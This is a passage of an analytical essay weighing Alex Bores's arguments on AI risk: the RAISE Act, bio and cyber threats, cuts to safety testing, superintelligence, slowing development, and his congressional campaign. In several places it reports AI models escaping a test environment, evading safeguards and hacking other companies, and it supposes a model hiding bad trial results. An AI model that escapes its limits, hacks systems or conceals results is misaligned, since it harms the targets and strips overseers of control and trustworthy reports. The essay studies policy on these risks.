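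Other researchers doubt that knowledge is what holds attackers back. The United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a bioweapon. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, said most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. (He isn't relaxed about AI, however, and would remove infectious disease research from training data.)

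The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on this scale. It is less reassuring if AI supplies the skill, because then attacks would be limited only by how few people want to carry them out. Still, most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist with AI, than about the untrained people in Bores's examples.

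Recent work on biological design gives that worry some support. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reports that researchers, publishing in Science, used an AI model to design viruses that infect and kill the bacterium E. coli. Such viruses could treat infections, but the same methods might one day help design weapons. That month, Esvelt told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that it was hard to see how science would avoid learning to make viruses that escape existing immunity, and that people should prepare for a world where others can "cause pandemics at will" (*Human viruses created by AI*, 2026).

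### Cyberattacks

Bores's statements about cyberattacks in 2025 are hard to reconcile. That spring he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, because the risk was largely here already and "maybe that ship has sailed." A few months later, in his Transformer article, he cited cyberattacks among the main reasons to pass the bill. He wrote that they could easily cause over $1 billion in damage, and that AI tools were cutting the time it took to turn a software flaw into a working attack from weeks to minutes.

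He is right about the damage, though attacks can cause it without AI. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost companies worldwide an estimated $10 billion. His example of AI's contribution was Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing a company's defenses. Within hours of its release, he wrote, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against businesses through flaws with no available fix. The discussions show that attackers were interested but not that they carried out an attack, and he gave no case in which AI had caused damage near $1 billion.

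The bill covers some cyberattacks but probably not the kind he described. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an archive copy of the version that passed, doesn't mention hacking in its definition of critical harm, so an attack could count only under the clause on crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. An attack would qualify if a model broke into a power company on its own and caused $1 billion in damage, because computer tampering is a crime in New York. An attack by a gang that picked the targets and used a model to write the code would probably not qualify, however much damage it did.

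His spring remark was therefore too sweeping, since the bill did cover autonomous attacks. His article erred the other way, citing human-directed attacks to argue for a bill that mostly excluded them. The final law mentions cyberattacks, but New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps the condition that no human meaningfully oversees or directs the model.

That condition looked more restrictive in 2025 than it does now. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, and models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked other companies during testing, according to *AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office.

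### The race to cut testing

The article's main argument is about competition. Bores asks readers to imagine that Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts its own testing to three months for the next model, "Then two. Then one." Both might prefer that everyone test for six months, but either would lose customers by doing so alone. A legal minimum would let them keep testing without falling behind.

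Bores wrote that laboratories were already shortening their tests, and some evidence supports this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

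OpenAI has a point, because automated tests can cover in a day what used to take people weeks. But some questions take longer to answer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of work from its participants, so no company could fit a similar trial into a one-month testing period. The report supports Bores on the direction of change at one company, but it doesn't show that the whole industry is moving toward one month of testing.

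His bill might not have stopped testing times from shrinking, because it set no minimum. The release ban might have let the attorney general challenge a model rushed out after a month of tests, but it did not survive into the final law. A large developer that makes a major change to its safety plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could cut testing from six months to one if it explained the change publicly. The embarrassment might deter some companies, but this requirement is much weaker than the minimum his argument calls for.

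### The cybersecurity comparison

Opponents said that state rules would slow innovation and drive companies away. Bores sometimes answered with the industry's own statements. In the Assembly debate, he said that developers had estimated the burden in their own memos at one additional full-time employee.

In the Transformer article he relied on New York's cybersecurity laws instead. The state imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017, and its SHIELD Act of 2019 extended data security duties to any business that handles New Yorkers' private information. Companies must run security programs, document them and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that don't comply. Wall Street "did not relocate to Delaware," as Bores put it, and New York is still a financial capital.

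This is a good answer to the claim that companies would leave. The SHIELD Act applies to New Yorkers' data wherever a business is based, and the RAISE Act applies to any covered model operating in the state, so a developer would gain little by moving its offices. The answer is weaker on innovation, because banks have many reasons to stay in New York, and their presence doesn't show what the rules cost them or what they might otherwise have built.

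A different objection is that 50 states could write 50 different laws. Bores takes this objection seriously. He told Labenz that his earlier bill on tech workers' inventions copied California's law exactly, and that the industry supported it for that reason even though it limited what companies could do.

The comparison with cybersecurity is least convincing on enforcement. Regulators and courts can learn what reasonable security looks like from thousands of company breaches. Batalis counts fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history, so a New York official deciding whether an AI developer has done enough to prevent one would have almost no past cases for comparison.

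## Superintelligence, loss of control and slowing development, 2026

In early 2025 Bores said the danger of AI came from models that nobody had built yet. By April 2026, during his run for Congress, he saw no reason why companies would not build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task). He wanted to slow development until alignment research had made much more progress.

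The AI platform he released that February did not go nearly so far. Most of the proposals listed in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) concern children, privacy, deepfakes, data centers and jobs. For frontier models, Bores proposed independent safety testing, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and work with allies on standards to prevent an arms race. The testing would have restored something like the outside audits he lost in Albany, this time at the national level, but none of these measures would hold back a model that passed its tests.

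Asked on The Ezra Klein Show how his views had changed since he worked on the RAISE Act, Bores said AI had moved much faster than he expected and legislation much more slowly. He also thought there was a significant chance that AI would eventually replace all human labor, which Klein doubted.

Bores told Klein he saw no reason why superintelligence won't arrive, but he did not say when he thought it would. Someone could hold that view and still expect it to take fifty years. The speed of recent progress is some reason to expect it sooner, but Bores's statements in 2025 didn't include a forecast, so it is hard to tell when he expected it.

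Bores told Klein that directing AI toward good purposes does not solve the alignment problem, because a system pursuing a good goal could go off in an entirely different direction. For instance, a model told to get drugs approved quickly might learn to hide bad trial results.

### How likely, and how soon

Bores has declined to give his own probability of catastrophe. In May 2026 the journalist Ben Smith asked him for his "p-doom," a half-joking term for the chance that AI brings about the apocalypse. In The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), Bores answered that the risk is large enough for Washington to take seriously. He would not choose between 5 and 10 percent, but agreed that the figure was in whole percentage points. He said the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and thought this was reasonable.

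Bores accepts that the chance of extinction is at least 1 percent and does not dispute an estimate of 10 percent. He thinks the exact number matters little, because any chance measurable in percentage points should make the federal government act.

That is a good argument for an easy precaution such as a written safety plan, but it doesn't settle how much more to do. Slowing the whole industry would impose a far greater burden, so it matters a great deal whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

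The 10 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with his March 2025 statement that a third to a half of the top researchers surveyed gave a 10 percent chance of disaster. If he meant 10 percent or more, at least half of them gave a lower number, and the median must be 10 percent at most. He may have had a different survey in mind in May, but he did not name one.

A bigger gap is that he gave no time frame. If the risk is 10 percent over the next ten years, spread evenly, it is about 1 percent a year. If it is 10 percent over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year. Waiting two years for Congress to act would then carry about a 2 percent chance of extinction on the ten-year time frame and 0.2 percent on the century one. Others have been more specific. A departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at more than 10 percent, according to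 Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Smith also asked whether Bores shared the outlook of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Bores said no, explaining that he had read the book with interest but disagreed about "the exact calculations." He did not say which steps of the argument he rejects.

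### How he would slow development

Klein asked Bores why he would not try to stop superintelligence if he thought it was coming and nobody knew how to control it. Bores replied that trying to block it himself would make little difference at this point. If he had the power, he would slow development until there were better guarantees about where it was heading. Since he did not, he would start with diplomacy. He wanted the United States to talk to other countries, including China, to reduce the sense of an arms race, and to help build a universal system for verifying what everyone was doing with AI.

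Bores made the same argument about companies that cut safety testing because a rival might launch first. In this case, neither government wants to slow down alone. Each would have less to fear from an agreement if it could check that the other had slowed down too.

Bores said verification should cover both the models and the chips, including where the chips are and how people are using them. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialized chips, and few companies make them, so governments have some chance of tracking them. One way to check a chip's location, which Bores didn't discuss, is to time its reply to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

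Checking what chips are doing is harder, since training a new model and serving customers can look similar from outside. Checking the models is harder still, because a model is a file that people can copy, and an inspector who examines one copy learns nothing about a better model the developer has kept back.

Chip tracking also has the same weakness as the RAISE Act's computing threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a country could do the same work with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. An agreement based on chips might therefore work for some years, but probably not permanently. It would also require the Chinese government to want a deal, and Bores gave Klein no evidence that it does.

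Bores spoke of much more progress on alignment as the condition for speeding up again, but he did not say how much would be enough. A slowdown with no agreed end could become a permanent halt, or collapse as soon as one company declared the problem solved. Two of his other proposals might help. He wanted the federal government to hire AI experts at competitive pay, noting that states already find the money for football coaches. With their own experts, officials would at least not have to take a company's word that its model was safe. He also wanted the government to copy Empire AI, New York's publicly funded computing cluster for universities, and direct some of the research toward alignment.

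Slowing AI development has drawbacks, and Bores has a personal reason to care about them. His mother has multiple sclerosis, and he told The New York Editorial Board that he was excited about what AI could do for autoimmune diseases. A slowdown that delayed a treatment by five years would harm patients.

But he and Klein also discussed how much of the delay in medicine has other causes. A company with thousands of promising molecules still needs animal tests, trial volunteers and regulatory approval. Bores's favorite example of AI helping science, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, is a specialized tool, and a slowdown aimed at the most capable general models could leave such tools unaffected. That makes his position easier to defend, though some benefits would still come later.

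### The data center moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed slowing AI more directly, with a moratorium on data center construction until Congress passed real protections. Bores told Klein that if he could pass any bill he liked, he would pass those protections rather than the moratorium. He still defended the moratorium as a negotiating tactic. He did not think its sponsors expected it to pass a divided Congress, and he said they were right to ask why construction should go ahead before the regulatory work was done.

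This is a reasonable position for a legislator, since a threat to halt construction gives companies a reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight. But the threat only works if companies think it might happen, and Bores said openly that he would prefer something else.

His data center plan also works against his wish to slow AI. The industry has plenty of money and badly wants speed, so he would offer developers a faster grid connection if they used mostly renewable energy, paid for their own upgrades and contributed extra to improve the wider grid. Data centers that did not meet these terms would go to the back of the line.

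The plan is clever energy policy, but it would also help the richest companies get their computers running sooner, including the ones they use to train frontier models. Bores told Klein that regulation had to come first, and strong safety rules could make the plan compatible with his goal of slowing AI development. Without those rules, the plan would speed that development up.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban on superintelligence. Bores instead described to Klein a delay, with development going ahead once people had better guarantees.

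### Two things he calls control

Bores often talks about control, a word he uses for two problems: whether people can direct, correct or stop an AI system, and whether the public has any say over the companies that build it. He raised both when the editorial board asked what the world would look like in May 2027 if he lost. He predicted that AI would still be under the control of "five billionaires, insofar as they still have control, which is a whole other question."

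Whether the public has a say over superintelligence is a separate question from whether anyone can control it. A company could build a superintelligence that obeyed its chief executive perfectly while the public had no say. A country could also hold a referendum on every new model and still build one that nobody could stop, because voting doesn't solve the technical problem of aligning it.

Bores came close to explaining the link when he and Klein discussed who should hold such a system. Klein was uneasy about private companies building what amounted to cyber superweapons, and just as uneasy about the Trump administration taking them over. Bores agreed that both were deeply uncomfortable and said Congress had to settle the division of power by law. Who holds the system is the most important question about it if it can be controlled, but hardly matters otherwise.

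The two problems affect each other in practice. A public with influence over AI companies could force them to slow down, which would give alignment researchers more time. It could also demand cheaper AI and more of it, so public control does not guarantee the cautious answer Bores hopes for.

As the primary approached, Bores talked more about the public having a say in AI. In June, in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he wrote about children's brains, jobs and the environment, and compared the moment to earlier periods of industrialization, when the central question was "Who sets the terms?" He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or AI escaping human control. This was sensible campaigning, because many more voters worry about their jobs than about alignment. But people who read only that article would not have guessed that he considered 10 percent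 a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction.

### His opponents' case

The main opposition came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. An early ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). Klein read Bores a statement in which Brockman said that being pro-AI does not mean opposing regulation, and that he wanted careful policies that secure the benefits, reduce the risks and stay flexible as the technology changes.

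Bores replied that his platform included a national framework, so his opponents would be supporting him if they wanted one. He believes they want no regulation and attacked him because he had shown he could pass a bill.

Bores has a strong case on the patchwork of state laws. He told the editorial board that most AI regulation should be federal, and that the one criticism of the RAISE Act he agreed with was "This shouldn't be settled in Albany." But he also said that states should be able to pass stricter rules than Washington's in most cases. A sincere supporter of one national standard would disagree with him there, because the ad warned about 50 states adding their own requirements.

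Bores's claim about motives is harder to prove, because someone can want national rules and still think his are too strict. The best evidence for it is the push to block state AI laws, first in Congress, where it failed, and then through an executive order from President Trump. If the federal government blocks state laws before passing its own, there will be no regulation, whatever anyone intended.

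Bores also benefited from industry money. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, spent to support him, while Leading the Future spent more than $7.6 million to oppose him, as Gioino reports in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (2026). Bores held his views on risk long before this spending, and the money doesn't make them wrong. But voters were watching two parts of the AI industry, both with commercial interests in the outcome, argue about how the industry should be regulated.

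### After the primary

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, on June 23. He had predicted that his defeat would frighten politicians everywhere away from regulating AI. The day after the vote, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was neither a simple victory for super PAC money nor a sign that future candidates would avoid the subject. In September, Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the election, along with 16 members of Congress in the previous week alone. All were Democrats. These contacts run counter to his prediction, although they do not show that the politicians will pass AI laws.

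By early September he had made his call to slow down more concrete, joining Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, the sponsors of California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, in asking the leading companies for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework." *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes a framework in which the companies would jointly negotiate limits on the pace of development, and third parties would verify that they kept to them until safety research caught up. The lawmakers cited reports that OpenAI's models had evaded safeguards and broken into another company's systems.

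That incident is better evidence for his concern about control than anything he had in 2025, when he relied on surveys and warnings about future models. It showed that a leading developer could not always keep its models within the limits it set. It was not a full loss of control if people could still find out what the models were doing and shut them down. The lawmakers called it a "warning shot," which seems about right.

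Bores's support for the proposed pact is odd, because he had spent two years arguing that voluntary promises fail when companies compete. Outside verification would answer part of that objection, since no company would have to trust its rivals' word. But verification would only reveal cheating, and without a law behind the pact, a company caught cheating could leave and one that never joined could pull ahead. American companies that agreed to hold back products together might also face antitrust challenges. Bores and his colleagues said the pact would not replace government action but was something companies could do immediately, while governments caught up. As an interim step it is worth trying, though it is weaker than the international agreement he described to Klein.

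That same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). Bores told Gioino that the urgency had changed a lot since the resignation, but the basics had not. That is a fair assessment. Giving up a job at a leading laboratory over a danger is good evidence that a researcher sincerely believes in it, but the researcher can still be mistaken, and a resignation adds no new measurement of what the models can do.

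The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that it is time to challenge that story. His argument is a problem for Bores, who has drawn much of his evidence from the companies and their employees. It applies less to the break-in, which was an event rather than a forecast.

On September 15 Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. He planned to work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states and help them find "a shared floor of an agenda" on AI. The nonprofit's name refers to the public's say over companies, but Bores also continued to warn about rapid progress in AI. Two weeks after the launch, he discussed those warnings on the New York public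 radio station WNYC, in an episode called *Agita over the AI apocalypse*.

The case for Who Decides depends on what the public wants, but Bores has used the same figure for two different claims about public opinion. In May he said that 80 percent of Americans see both benefits and risks in AI and want a say in it. In September he told Gioino that 80 percent want more regulation. Gioino compared this with a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March, in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. Bores is therefore right that majorities in both parties want more regulation, though the gap between the parties is wider than he suggests. But people who want more regulation may be thinking of chatbots for children or their electricity bills, and the survey doesn't show that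 they would support slowing the development of frontier models.
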